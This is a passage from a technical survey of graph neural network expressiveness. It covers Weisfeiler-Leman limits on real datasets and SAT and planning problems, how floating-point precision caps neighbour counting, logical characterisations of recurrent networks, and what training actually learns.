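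| IMDB-M (film collaborations) | 19 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 63.27 |

After three rounds, WL distinguishes all the structurally different graphs in ten of the eleven datasets. The limits for the two film datasets are low because these datasets contain many copies of the same graph with different labels, so no deterministic classifier that uses only the graph could do better. Zopf concludes that expressiveness doesn't limit the performance of GNNs in practice.

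*What Expressivity Theory Misses* (Kemper, Wollschläger and Günnemann, 2025) found the same on newer benchmarks. WL distinguishes all the graphs in six datasets and more than 99.99% in the full version of ZINC, a large collection of molecules. Networks more expressive than WL still score better on ZINC, and the papers that introduce them often credit their expressiveness. Kemper and colleagues argue that expressiveness can't be the reason if WL already separates nearly all the graphs. They attribute the advantage to designs that make rings easy to detect, since rings matter for the properties of molecules. A survey, *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* (2026), reports a similar theoretical result, that additional expressiveness helps only when it separates the classes by a wider margin.

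These results are good evidence that datasets seldom contain pairs of graphs that WL confuses. But they concern which graphs a network can tell apart, not which properties it can compute on all graphs. When every graph in a dataset has its own WL colours, a sufficiently large network could reach 100% accuracy by storing a separate answer for each one, but that wouldn't show that it could classify new graphs. In Zopf's figures for DD, a dataset of proteins, counting the nodes of each colour and ignoring the edges identifies 99.32% of the graphs and allows an accuracy of 100%, but it doesn't follow that a network without edges could classify a new protein.

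Decalin has two rings of six carbon atoms that share a bond, while bicyclopentyl has two rings of five joined by a bond. WL cannot distinguish these molecules, which both have the formula C₁₀H₁₈. A local network that receives only the atoms and bonds therefore cannot compute "x lies on a ring of six" for all molecules, even if it gives every molecule in its training set a different vector. To do well on new molecules, it must rely on another feature that usually accompanies such a ring.

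How much this matters depends on which molecules are in the dataset. Kemper and colleagues cite work by Paolo Pellizzoni and colleagues, who found conditions under which ordinary GNNs can count small rings and showed that many real datasets meet them. Bahi thinks that many node classification tasks are limited by a lack of data or by over-smoothing, where the nodes' vectors become too similar after many layers. But he considers expressiveness the limiting factor for molecular properties that depend on counting rings.

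Kemper and colleagues also object that logical characterisations only sort properties into possible and impossible, although some possible properties are much harder to learn than others. They propose a measure of difficulty based on the chance that the necessary information survives if messages can get lost. This measure is infinite exactly when no network of the given design can distinguish two nodes that need different answers. So they accept the impossibility results but dispute that these explain how well networks do on ordinary data. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling* (2023) likewise argues for judging expressiveness by the requirements of a particular task and its data.

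### Formulas that do contain the hard cases

In some applications, inputs that expose the limits of WL are common. One such application is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula is true. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of its literals to be true. A literal is a variable or its negation. Researchers have trained GNNs to solve such problems on a graph with a node for every literal and clause. Edges connect each clause to its literals and each variable to its negation.

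WL cannot separate the following two formulas. The first requires x₁ = x₃, x₁ ≠ x₂ and x₂ ≠ x₃, and is satisfied when x₁ and x₃ are true and x₂ is false. The second replaces the last condition with x₂ = x₃, which makes it unsatisfiable. In the graphs of both formulas, every literal belongs to exactly two clauses and every clause has exactly two literals, so a local network gives both formulas the same answer. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (Peltonen and Wattenhofer, 2026) proves that every higher-order version of WL also fails to separate some satisfiable formula from an unsatisfiable one.

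Peltonen and Wattenhofer then checked how often WL is too weak on actual test problems. A local network that outputs a truth value for each literal must give the same value to all literals with the same WL colour. They added this requirement to formulas known to be satisfiable and checked whether the formulas were still satisfiable. If a formula was not, no local network can output a correct solution for it.

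On randomly generated formulas, WL was almost always strong enough, usually after three or four rounds. The exceptions were 2.0% of the formulas in one family and 0.3% in another. On problems from the International SAT Competition, which come from areas such as cryptography, scheduling and hardware checking, WL was strong enough for only 234 of 448. It failed on at least one problem in 38 of the 69 families. WL was strong enough for all 18 problems about Hamiltonian cycles but none of the 11 about multiplier circuits.

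Developers often train these networks on random formulas because they are easy to generate. If they searched only their training data for inputs that expose the failure the theorem predicts, they would find hardly any and might wrongly conclude that the theorem doesn't matter for industrial problems.

A more expressive network would not fix all 214 failures. For example, swapping x and y leaves the formula "exactly one of x and y is true" unchanged, so any deterministic network that ignores the order of the nodes must give both variables the same value, even if it can distinguish all graphs with different structures. Solving this formula requires a way to break the tie, such as random numbers at the nodes. Peltonen and Wattenhofer's test doesn't separate these cases from the ones where WL misses a real difference. Passing the test doesn't guarantee success either, since it shows only that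 WL doesn't rule out a solution.

### Predicting failures in planning

The best evidence that the logic can predict failures comes from automated planning, where a program has to find a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. A state consists of objects and the relations between them, so a graph can represent it. The aim is a general policy, one rule for choosing actions that works for any number of objects.

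In *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (2021), Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner worked out which logic each planning task needs before looking at the networks' performance. They trained a GNN to predict the number of steps to the goal, so that a policy could always move to the next state with the smallest number. In one task, a robot arm has to remove all the blocks on top of a given block. This takes 2n + H steps, where n is the number of blocks above the given block and H is 1 if the arm is holding a block and 0 otherwise. C2 can express the features needed to compute this number.

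The exception is a task called Rovers, in which vehicles collect soil samples. Each rover has its own map of where it can drive, so a basic fact has the form "rover r can drive from x to y". To find the rover closest to a sample, we have to follow a path while keeping track of which rover is driving. That takes three variables, r, x and y. Ståhlberg and colleagues found, as they had predicted, that the GNN learned general optimal policies in the tasks where C2 is enough but not in those that need a third variable.

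A failure to learn Rovers may also have causes unrelated to logic. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2022) provides a better test of the logical explanation. It adds facts to the input that C2 cannot define from the existing ones, such as whether a chain of relations of any length connects two objects. With suitable additions, GNNs could solve tasks whose policies need more than C2. The main practical argument for the logical approach is that we can use it to identify the missing relation, which a low score alone does not reveal.

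Many planning tasks may not need such additions. *WLPlan* (2024) reports that WL distinguished all pairs of training states in seven of the ten domains of a 2023 planning competition. More powerful tests separated additional pairs in only one domain, though they sometimes ran out of memory. But *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies* (Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2024) compares the states that WL distinguishes with those that actually differ in structure, and finds domains where WL's failure to distinguish states prevents any general policy from being learned.

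## Finite precision and the end of exact counting

To compute "x has more red neighbours than blue ones" on graphs of every size, a network must add up arbitrarily many 1s without error. The theorems so far mostly assume real numbers, which can be added exactly. Computers use floating-point numbers, or floats, which are rounded to a fixed number of significant digits. *Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2024) identifies which logics match networks that compute with floats, and when such networks are less expressive than networks that compute with reals.

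### A total that stops growing

A float has a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits, and an exponent that sets the scale. The bfloat16 format, common in machine learning, has eight significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 256, but only every second one from 256 to 512 and every fourth one from 512 to 1,024.

Suppose a node has 300 blue neighbours and the network adds 1 for each. The total reaches 256 without error. The next result should be 257, which is halfway between the floats 256 and 258. The usual rule for ties picks the float whose last binary digit is 0, which here is 256. Every further addition also gives 256, so the network cannot distinguish this node from one with 256 or a million blue neighbours.

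Formats with more digits stall later:

| Format | Significant binary digits | Adding 1s stalls at | Copies of any one value that can matter, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 256 | 896 |
| Half precision | 11 | 2,048 | 7,168 |
| Single precision | 24 | 16,777,216 | 58,720,256 |

Ahvonen and colleagues prove that every float format has such a limit, whatever value the network adds. Adding a positive number f never lowers the total, and the total cannot rise forever because there are only finitely many floats. Once adding f leaves the total unchanged, every later addition of f repeats the same calculation and changes nothing. For p binary digits, they show that copies beyond the first 2^(p+1) + 2^p + 2^(p−1) make no difference, which gives the values in the last column. This limit is higher than the point where adding 1s stops changing the total because some values stall at a higher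 total (in bfloat16, adding 1.5 repeatedly reaches 512) and because the total may start below zero.

### The order of addition

The order in which we add real numbers makes no difference, but the order in which we add floats can. Ahvonen and colleagues give an example with two significant decimal digits and the numbers 1, −1 and 0.01:

(1 + (−1)) + 0.01 = 0.01

(1 + 0.01) + (−1) = 0

The second sum loses the 0.01 because 1.01 has three digits and rounds to 1.

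Software always stores the nodes of a graph in some order. If a network adds the neighbours' values in that order, two nodes can get different outputs even though they have the same position in the graph. This breaks isomorphism invariance, the requirement that a network's outputs depend only on the graph, not on the order in which its nodes are stored. Ahvonen and colleagues therefore assume that the network sorts the values and adds them from smallest to largest. *Graph neural networks and MSO* (2025) makes the same assumption.

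The limit on counting also depends on sorting, which puts all copies of a value next to each other, so the argument about stalling applies to each value in turn. For example, let every red neighbour contribute 1 and every blue neighbour −1, and suppose a node has 280 red neighbours and 300 blue ones. In bfloat16, the blue neighbours bring the total down to −256, where it stalls, and the red ones then raise it to 24. A positive total should mean that the node has more red neighbours than blue, but it has fewer. Counting the colours separately and then subtracting can also give the wrong answer. With 400 red neighbours and 300 blue ones, both counts stall at 256, so the difference is 0.

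Real libraries often add differently. According to *Optimization of GNN Training Through Half-precision* (Tarafder, Gong and Kumar, 2024), the ordinary "+" on a graphics processor converts half-precision numbers to single precision before adding them. If the software also keeps the running total in single precision and rounds to half precision only at the end, 5,001 ones add up to 5,000 instead of stalling at 2,048. Many programs also split a node's neighbours among parallel threads, and the order in which the threads add their partial sums can change between runs.

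Cao and colleagues use a model of floats that adds everything exactly and rounds once, after the whole sum. This removes the counting limit for comparisons such as "more red than blue", which a network could then compute for any number of neighbours, even in bfloat16. With r red and b blue neighbours, the sum before rounding is exactly r − b, and no whole number other than 0 rounds to 0, so the sign is always correct. But an exact sum needs a register that gets longer as the number of neighbours grows, so a register of fixed length can only handle a limited number of neighbours.

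Finite precision also does not limit counting by itself. If eight-bit integers wrap around, so that 255 + 1 gives 0, a sum that adds 1 for each neighbour keeps changing with every neighbour added, and its last bit shows whether the number of neighbours is even. The floats used by Ahvonen and colleagues stay at the largest value instead of wrapping around.

### Networks that repeat one layer

Ahvonen and colleagues mainly study recurrent networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly instead of having a fixed number of layers. A recurrent network accepts a node if the node's vector is ever in a given set of accepting vectors. The graphs are directed, and a node's neighbours are the nodes its outgoing edges point to.

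The logic that matches recurrent float networks consists of programs with rules. One such program has two rules:

- At the start, X is true at x if x is red.
- In each round, X becomes true at x if X was true at some neighbour of x in the round before, and false otherwise.

After i rounds, X is true at the nodes from which a walk of exactly i steps leads to a red node. The program accepts a node if X is ever true there, so it accepts exactly the nodes that have a path to a red node. No network with a fixed number of layers can compute this property on all graphs. The program is written in a logic called the graded modal substitution calculus (GMSC). GMSC programs can have several predicates like X, and their rules can use everything in GML, including "at least k neighbours".

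Ahvonen and colleagues prove that recurrent float networks compute exactly the properties that GMSC programs define, whether or not FO can define them. Translating a network into a program is straightforward, because a node can have only finitely many vectors and the network counts the neighbours with each vector only up to some limit. The program has one predicate for each vector, and its rules list which combinations of neighbours' vectors lead from one vector to another.

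In the other direction, the simple update rule with truncated ReLU is enough. As in the construction for GML, the network evaluates a formula one level at a time. But a recurrent network accepts as soon as an accepting vector appears, so an unfinished evaluation could make it accept by mistake. Half of each vector therefore serves as a clock that tracks which level to evaluate, and the network can accept only when the evaluation is complete.

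The float format in this proof depends on the program, since it must represent every number k that the program uses. A network in a fixed format cannot even compute every property that GML can express. If it adds in sorted order in bfloat16, it cannot compute "x has at least 1,000 blue neighbours", because at most 896 copies of a value can affect the sum.

Recurrent networks of this kind also cannot compute "no path leads from x to a red node", even with more precision. Suppose one did. On a directed ring of blue nodes, it would have to accept every node after some number of rounds t. On a directed line of t + 1 blue nodes followed by a red one, the first node gets the same vectors as a node on the ring for the first t rounds. The network therefore accepts it, although a path leads from it to the red node. Ahvonen and colleagues report that adding a global readout makes this property expressible.

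Recurrent networks with real numbers and arbitrary functions inside the layer match a much larger logic, in which a formula can join infinitely many GML formulas with "or". For example, "the number of x's neighbours is prime" is the infinite formula "x has exactly 2 neighbours, or exactly 3, or exactly 5", and so on. Any set of whole numbers can replace the primes, including undecidable sets, for which no algorithm can determine whether a given number belongs. Ahvonen and colleagues regard this result as a theoretical upper bound.

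This power comes from having infinitely many states and a layer that can apply any function to them. It doesn't depend on the infinitely many digits of real numbers, since the networks in the proof encode their states as whole numbers. A float network cannot compute an undecidable property. If it has s possible vectors and the graph has n nodes, there are at most sⁿ ways to assign vectors to nodes, so the network eventually repeats an assignment. We can simulate it until then and check whether it has accepted.

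### Properties on which floats and reals agree

Monadic second-order logic (MSO) extends FO with quantifiers over sets of nodes. If X is a set variable, X(y) means that y belongs to the set. MSO can define "a path leads from x to a red node":

∀X ( ( X(x) ∧ ∀y ∀z ( X(y) ∧ E(y, z) → X(z) ) ) → ∃y ( X(y) ∧ Red(y) ) )

The formula means that every set that contains x and has no edge leading out of it also contains a red node. The smallest such set consists of x and every node reachable from x. MSO can also express that a graph can be coloured with three colours so that neighbours always differ, because it can quantify over the set of nodes of each colour. But it has no general way to compare the sizes of two sets.

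Ahvonen and colleagues prove that a recurrent network with real numbers can compute an MSO-definable property if and only if a recurrent network with floats can. The proof uses the fact that a recurrent network's answer at a node depends only on the node's unravelling, which may now be an infinite tree. In 1996, David Janin and Igor Walukiewicz showed that a tree automaton with finitely many states can check any MSO formula on such trees. The automaton starts at the root and moves down to the children. Its rules can require, say, that three different children continue in a certain state, but the numbers in these rules are fixed. The check therefore requires counting only up to a limit, and a GMSC program can perform it.

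The theorem guarantees that a suitable float network exists in some format, but not that rounding the weights of a particular network designed for real numbers will preserve its answers.

Float networks can also compute some properties that MSO cannot define, such as the property that every path from x reaches a dead end after the same number of steps. The GMSC program for this property starts with X true at all nodes without outgoing edges. In each later round, X is true at a node if the node has neighbours and X was true at all of them in the previous round.

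For networks with a fixed number of layers, floats and reals also agree on all MSO properties, and both compute exactly those in GML. Outside MSO they differ. With real numbers and arbitrary functions, fixed-layer networks match infinite "or" formulas whose parts are GML formulas nested up to some fixed depth. With floats, they match GML exactly, and this result is not limited to properties that FO can define. Float networks have bounded aggregation, and Cuenca Grau and colleagues proved that networks with bounded aggregation compute only properties in GML. Therefore, no fixed-layer float network that adds in sorted order can compute "more red neighbours than blue". Similarly, *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (2025) finds that with floats, its match between graph transformers and a logic holds without the restriction to FO.

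### How large the neighbourhoods have to be

The counting limit affects answers only if some node has enough neighbours to reach it. Tarafder and colleagues list the sizes of sixteen graphs that researchers use to test GNN software. Dividing edges by nodes gives an average of 4 neighbours in Cora, a network of scientific papers, 51 in the shopping network Ogb-Product and 493 in a graph of Reddit discussions. An average node in the Reddit graph has more neighbours than a layer can count by adding 1s in bfloat16. In single precision, a layer can count to 16.8 million, and the largest of the sixteen graphs has only 4.8 million nodes, so it can count any node's neighbours exactly.

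For a network in single precision, the match with GML is correct but not very informative. If both counts stop increasing at 16,777,216, "more red neighbours than blue" becomes a GML formula with 16,777,216 parts joined by "or". The first part is "at least 1 red neighbour and not at least 1 blue one", the second is the same with 2, and so on. The Presburger formula for the same network over the real numbers has a single condition, that the number of red neighbours minus the number of blue ones is at least 1. The two formulas agree on every graph where no node has more than 16 million neighbours. The theory for real-number networks therefore describes this network better on the graphs it will be used on, even though only the theory for floating-point networks is correct for all graphs.

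Numbers grow faster in later layers. If each node has 493 neighbours, about 120 million three-step walks start at each node, which is too many for single precision to count exactly in general. Funk and Kojelis's test for a linear order computes n³ for a graph with n nodes. Single precision can represent every integer only up to 16,777,216, which is 256³, so it can represent all these cubes only up to n = 256.

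Learned weights can also cause errors with only a few neighbours. In double precision, which has 53 significant binary digits, adding 0.1 ten times gives slightly less than 1. If each neighbour contributes 0.1 and the network should output "true" when the total is at least 1, it would misclassify a node with ten neighbours.

Half precision can also cause overflow, sometimes before anyone notices a miscount. The largest half-precision number is about 65,500, and anything well above that becomes infinity. Tarafder and colleagues trained GNNs in half precision with DGL, a popular library, on the Reddit and Ogb-Product graphs. Sums over large neighbourhoods overflowed to infinity, later steps combined two infinities into "not a number", and accuracy collapsed. Some networks divide the sum by the number of neighbours, which would bring it back into range, but DGL divided only after the sum had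 overflowed. The usual version of GIN uses a plain sum, with no division to keep it in range.

Their own system, HalfGNN, adds the neighbours' values in small batches and divides each batch's total by the number of neighbours. For GIN, it replaces the sum with one tenth of the mean. With these changes, its accuracy was within 1% of DGL's single-precision accuracy on all five labelled datasets. But a mean doesn't preserve the number of neighbours, so this repair prevents overflow by removing the counting that made sums more expressive. The good results suggest that the labels in these datasets hardly depend on exact counts.

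Developers also compress trained networks by storing numbers with very few bits, which is called quantisation. *LoRAP* (2026) reports that minimising the rounding error at each node can still leave the aggregated values far from those of the original network. Its method therefore trains small corrections to minimise the error after aggregation.

### How many bits it takes to match WL

The theorem that GNNs can match the Weisfeiler-Leman test also relies on exact sums. In the construction Grohe presents, each colour gets its own digit in base 2n. For a graph with 1,000 nodes and as many colours, a sum can have 1,000 digits of 11 bits each, or 11,000 bits in total, while single precision has only 24 significant bits.

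Much shorter messages are enough if a small chance of error is acceptable. In *Exponentially Improving the Complexity of Simulating the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test*, Aamand, Chen and colleagues (2022) assign a random bit to each colour and have every node add up its neighbours' bits. If two nodes have different multisets of neighbours' colours, their totals differ with probability at least ½. With twenty independent sets of random bits, the chance that all twenty totals agree is at most about one in a million. The final construction needs messages of only O(log n) bits, and it generates the random bits from a short random seed, so the network stays small too. They also prove that messages cannot be substantially shorter. However, the totals can be as large as the number of neighbours, so adding up the bits in bfloat16 could stall as before.

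A node's vector can even be a single number. *On dimensionality of feature vectors in MPNNs* (Bravo, Kozachinskiy and Rojas, 2024) gives a simple proof of this result, which Tal Amir and colleagues found in 2023. If the colours have the codes √2, √3 and √5, a sum such as 2√2 + 3√5 determines how often each colour occurs, because no other whole-number combination of these roots gives the same value. An activation function such as the logistic function can produce new codes with this property in every layer, for almost any choice of a single weight.

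The proof requires unlimited precision, so Bravo and colleagues measured how much was needed in practice. They tried 50 random weights on two collections of random graphs, each containing 300 graphs with 50 to 250 nodes. In each collection, at least 44 of the weights matched WL on all 300 graphs. On random graphs with up to 3,000 nodes, the number of bits needed grew roughly like the logarithm of the number of nodes. Some growth is unavoidable, since different colours need different codes. WL finds 2,365 colours in the Cora graph, and giving each its own code takes at least 12 bits.

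*How Hard Is It for Message-Passing GNNs to Simulate One Step* (Cui, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that the resources needed to match WL also depend on whether the same weights must work for every graph. The new colours in each round of WL are pairs, which a network with a limited list of colour names must rename. Two nodes, even at opposite ends of the graph, must get the same name exactly when they have the same pair.

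If one network must do this without error on all graphs, then on some graphs the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to

D + m / (w p),

where D is the largest distance between two nodes, m is the number of edges, and each message consists of w numbers of p bits. For a million edges and messages of 256 numbers in half precision, m / (w p) is about 244, and this is for a single round of WL. The proof hides two long strings of bits in distant parts of a graph, so that the correct colours reveal whether the strings are equal. Checking this with certainty requires sending about as many bits as the strings contain.

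The requirements are much lower if the network may sometimes fail. With random weights, one layer is enough if there are at least 3n²/(2q) names, where q is the acceptable probability of failure on a given graph. For 1,000 nodes and q = 1%, that is 150 million names, or 28 bits. If we can choose the weights after seeing the graph, one layer with 10-bit messages is enough. Cui and colleagues note that their lower bounds come from specially constructed graphs, and that nobody has proved similar bounds for typical graphs. Their constructions also allow unlimited computation at each node.

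For ReLU networks of fixed size, more bits don't always help. *On the power of graph neural networks* (2023) proves that for any network with a piecewise polynomial activation function, such as ReLU, and any number of rounds, there are two trees whose roots WL separates after two rounds but the network does not separate within the given number. This holds even if the network computes with exact real numbers. The logistic function is not piecewise polynomial, which is why a single network of the kind Bravo and colleagues describe can match WL on graphs of every size, given enough bits for each graph.

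## What training finds among the functions a network could compute

An impossibility theorem covers every choice of weights, including those that training produces. But a theorem that some network captures a property doesn't guarantee that training will find suitable weights. Training usually relies on gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error on the training examples. Wang and Zhang (2023) point out in *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness* that expressiveness theory describes a whole set of functions, which training has to search.

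Take the formula "x is red and has at least two blue neighbours". The network in Barceló and colleagues' proof has two layers and one entry for each of the four subformulas. Training could instead find a single layer that computes

σ(3r + b − 4),

where r is 1 if x is red and 0 otherwise, b is the number of blue neighbours, and σ is the truncated ReLU. A red node gets 0 with one blue neighbour and 1 with two or more. A node that isn't red gets 0 with up to four blue neighbours, but with five it gets 1, which is wrong. No number in this network stands for "x has at least two blue neighbours". If no node in the training data has more than four blue neighbours, both networks fit the data perfectly.

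Adding nodes with more neighbours to the training data doesn't remove the problem. If the training nodes have up to B blue neighbours, σ(Br + b − B − 1) fits all of them and first fails on a node with B + 2. But the weight on r has to grow with B, whereas the weights in the correct two-layer network never exceed 1, so a penalty on large weights would favour the correct network once B is large enough.

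### From a finite training set to all graphs

For some designs, a finite training set can rule out every wrong network. Consider a local network with one layer that aggregates with the maximum, on graphs with two colours. Its output at a node depends only on the node's colour and on which colours occur among the neighbours, so there are 2 × 4 = 8 kinds of node. If the property to be learned also depends only on these, as every modal formula without nested quantifiers does, then a network that is right about one node of each kind is right about every node of every graph. With two layers there are at most 2 × 2⁸ = 512 kinds. If the aggregation can count up to two, there are as many kinds as descriptions in Otto's proof, up to 775 million with two layers, which is too many for any realistic training set.

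Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, develop a similar argument for inputs that can vary continuously, such as graphs with lengths on their edges. An input is a graph together with a chosen node. The argument needs a measure of distance between inputs that meets two conditions:

- For every r > 0 there is a finite *cover*, a finite set of inputs such that every input, in a graph of any size, is within distance r of one of them.
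- Every network in the class is *Lipschitz*, which means that its outputs at two inputs differ by at most some constant times the distance between them. The function we want the network to learn must be Lipschitz too.

The training set is a cover. The goal of training is to minimise a loss, the average error on the training set plus a penalty η · max(B − B\*, 0). Here B is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant computed from its weights, B\* is the corresponding bound for the target function, and η sets the strength of the penalty.

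Suppose training reaches a very small loss. Any input x has a training input x′ within distance r, and the error at x is at most the sum of three parts:

1. The network's outputs at x and x′ differ by at most B r, and the penalty keeps B from being much larger than B\*.
2. The network's output at x′ is close to the correct answer, because x′ is in the training set.
3. The correct answers at x and x′ differ by at most B\* r.

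If B and B\* are both 2, r is 0.01 and the error on each training example is at most 0.01, the network's error is at most 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.05. This bound holds for every input, including graphs far larger than any in the training set. But the loss is an average, so the error on one of N training examples can be up to N times the loss. A large cover therefore requires a very small loss to guarantee an error of at most 0.01 on every example.

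A finite cover can exist for graphs of every size because a network that averages treats a node with a third of its neighbours blue the same way whether it has 3 neighbours or 3,000. Wittig and colleagues prove that the conditions hold for the mean, the maximum, the minimum and a normalised sum.

They don't hold for the plain sum. One layer that uses the sum can compute a node's number of neighbours, and in complete graphs, where every node has an edge to every other, this number can be 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit. If the number of neighbours is Lipschitz with constant M, any two of these cases are at least 1/M apart, so for small r each needs its own training example. This does not prove that training a sum network must fail, and the obstacle disappears if the number of neighbours is limited. But this guarantee does not cover the unlimited counting that lets local networks compute things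 GML cannot express.

### Learning shortest paths

The most detailed example is the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths from a source node. The source starts with the value 0 and every other node with a very large value. In each step, a node compares its own value with each neighbour's value plus the length of the edge between them, and keeps the smallest. After K steps, the value of each node that the source can reach in at most K edges is the length of the shortest such path. A network with K layers and minimum aggregation can carry out these K steps exactly.

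Wittig and colleagues prove that K + 1 path graphs are enough to train such a network when training penalizes the absolute values of the weights. If the loss comes within ε of its minimum, for some ε below ½, the error at a node whose correct value is d is at most ε(d + 1) on graphs of any size. With ε = 0.01 and d = 99, the error is at most 1. The guarantee covers only K steps of the algorithm, and both the edge lengths in the training graphs and the penalty strength grow exponentially with K.

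In the experiments, two-layer networks learned two steps of the algorithm from a small set of path graphs and close variants. The table shows the average error on new graphs, with each node's error divided by d + 1.

| Test graphs | 64 nodes | 256 nodes | 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 6.4 neighbours on average | 0.0035 | 0.0033 | 0.0030 |
| Random, each edge present with probability 0.1 | 0.0034 | 0.0037 | 0.0038 |
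| Mixed, including stars, paths and complete graphs | 0.0032 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| Mixed, source not marked | 0.8393 | 0.8368 | 0.8217 |

When the source is marked, the error hardly changes as the graphs become sixteen times larger. After training, most of the weights were zero, the biases were close to zero, and the few remaining weights were positive, so gradient descent found something close to what a person might write by hand. Replacing the penalty with the common one on squared weights raised the average error on mixed graphs with 64 nodes tenfold, to 0.0336, and the error varied widely between training runs. The two versions have the same architecture and training data, so expressiveness cannot explain the difference.

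The last row of the table illustrates an impossibility result. Wittig and colleagues prove that networks no stronger than WL cannot approximate shortest-path lengths if nothing marks the source. Such networks also can't approximate the total weight of a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes. For example, six nodes can each have two edges of weight 1 and one edge of weight 10. The weight-1 edges can form either a ring of six nodes or two triangles linked by the weight-10 edges. WL gives every node in both graphs the same label, so the network gives both graphs the same output. But the minimum spanning tree has weight 5 in the first graph and 14 in the second, so the output is wrong by at least 4.5 for one of them, whatever the network's parameters.

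The positive results assume that training on a suitable dataset reaches a small loss. Wittig and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent will reach it. They specify the training set for Bellman–Ford, but in general they prove only that a suitable one exists, and finding it may take a great deal of computation.

### When more expressive networks generalise worse

A more expressive network can make more distinctions, and it has to learn from the data which of them matter. Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Representational Learning*, trained increasingly expressive networks on labels that depended on the number of cycles in each graph. Moderately expressive networks, such as local networks with cycle counts as additional inputs, had the lowest test error. The most expressive ones overfitted, meaning they fitted the training graphs but did worse on new ones.

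Maskey and colleagues explain this with an upper bound on how much worse a network does on test graphs than on training graphs. They assume similar graphs are likely to have the same label. One term of the bound grows with the width of the network, the size of its weights and the largest number of neighbours. Another term measures how far the test graphs are from the nearest training graphs.

That distance depends on what the network can tell apart. Under a distance based on WL, the ring of six and the two triangles are at distance 0, so a network that learns the label of one applies it to the other. A network that receives triangle counts can treat them differently, which it needs to do if triangles affect the label. If they don't, separating the two graphs makes an example of one less useful for predicting the label of the other. In one setting that Maskey and colleagues analyse, the best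 network is exactly as expressive as the labels require.

An upper bound can show that a more expressive network has a weaker guarantee, but not that it does worse. The direct evidence that it does worse comes from the cycle experiment, which uses artificial labels. Maskey and colleagues also replaced more and more of the labels in three datasets of molecules with random ones. The training loss still fell to zero, but the test error rose sharply. The architecture was the same throughout, so its ability to separate the training graphs was no evidence that it would do well on new ones.

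### Losing expressiveness before training

Too little expressiveness can also limit what training achieves. In *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Gambling*, Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) pruned networks by setting a random 10% to 90% of the weights to zero before training and keeping them there. The title refers to the "lottery ticket hypothesis" that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that can be trained to match the whole. In 13,500 training runs on ten datasets, they measured how many of the structurally different graphs each network could tell apart before and after training.

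Except at the highest pruning rates, networks that could tell most graphs apart before training were likely to become nearly as accurate as the unpruned network, and those that could not were unlikely to. When pruning removed this ability, training rarely restored it. For every threshold Kummer and colleagues chose, at most 4% of the networks that started below it finished above it. Training usually reduced the number of graphs a network could tell apart, but this need not be harmful, because a classifier can give two graphs of the same class the same vector.

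Training the remaining weights cannot always restore what pruning removes. Ethanol and ethanethiol have the same graph, except that ethanol has an oxygen atom where ethanethiol has a sulphur atom. If pruning removes the first-layer weights that carry this difference, the network cannot distinguish the two molecules, whatever values its remaining weights take. This is an impossibility theorem about the smaller class of networks with zeros in those positions.

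Kummer and colleagues also calculate how much accuracy such a loss can cost. Suppose a dataset has I different graph structures, of which the network confuses U with some other structure, and C equally common classes. If the graphs are also spread evenly over the structures, the highest possible accuracy is

1 − (1 − 1/C) · U/I.

With two classes and a tenth of the structures confused, the formula gives 95%. It is a rough guide, since few real datasets are so evenly balanced. The 13,500 runs also do not show that lost expressiveness caused the lower accuracy, because pruning that makes many graphs indistinguishable probably damages a network in other ways too.

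### How much distinguishing power training realises

Wang and Zhang built the BREC benchmark to measure how much of its theoretical distinguishing power a network design achieves in practice. BREC contains 400 pairs of different graphs that WL cannot separate. For each pair, the test trains a new network to make its outputs for the two graphs as different as possible. Rounding errors alone can produce small differences, so the test also runs the network on several copies of the same graph with the nodes renumbered. A pair counts as distinguished only if the outputs for its two graphs differ by clearly more than the outputs for these copies.

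The stronger version of WL that colours pairs of nodes separates 270 of the 400 pairs. The network PPGN should be able to match it, but separated only 233 in Wang and Zhang's experiments. All 37 pairs it missed are among the 100 that follow the construction by Cai, Fürer and Immerman, a group that includes the largest graphs in the benchmark. The best of the GNNs they tested, I²-GNN, separated 281 pairs.

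More recent networks have almost solved the benchmark. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) keeps a vector for every pair of nodes and separates exactly the same 270 pairs of graphs as the corresponding version of WL. Its versions for groups of three and four nodes separate 380 and 399 pairs of graphs, again the same ones as the matching tests. So PPGN's shortfall was not a general limit on training. But the amount of computation rises steeply with the size of the groups. On a graph with 198 nodes, the largest size in BREC, each layer combines about 8 million triples of nodes if it works with pairs, and about 300 billion groups of five if it works with groups of four.

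BREC trains a separate network for every pair, so a high score doesn't show that a single network can learn a property. Che, Yang and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Property-Driven Evaluation of GNN Expressiveness at Scale*. They defined sixteen properties of directed graphs, including linear order, in a formal specification language and used the definitions to generate graphs with and without each property. They then compared nine ways of combining the nodes' final vectors into one vector for the graph.

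Most of the nine worked well on graphs larger than those in training. They often did poorly when each graph with the property was paired with one that lacked it and differed by only one or two edges. A random directed graph is very different from a linear order, so a network can learn to separate the two without learning the property itself. Funk and Kojelis's network recognises an order by comparing exact counts of edges and walks, but training on random counterexamples does little to make a network compute those counts.

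### Large random graphs

A network can also get good results on larger graphs simply because it gives nearly the same output on all of them. Adam-Day, Benedikt and colleagues (2024), in *Almost Surely Asymptotically Constant Graph Neural Networks*, prove that outputs become nearly constant in this way on several common kinds of random graph. Their theorem covers networks with mean aggregation, graph attention networks, and graph transformers that combine mean aggregation with a weighted average over all nodes. For any fixed weights, there is a constant such that the probability of the network's output differing from it by more than any given amount tends to 0 as the random graphs grow.

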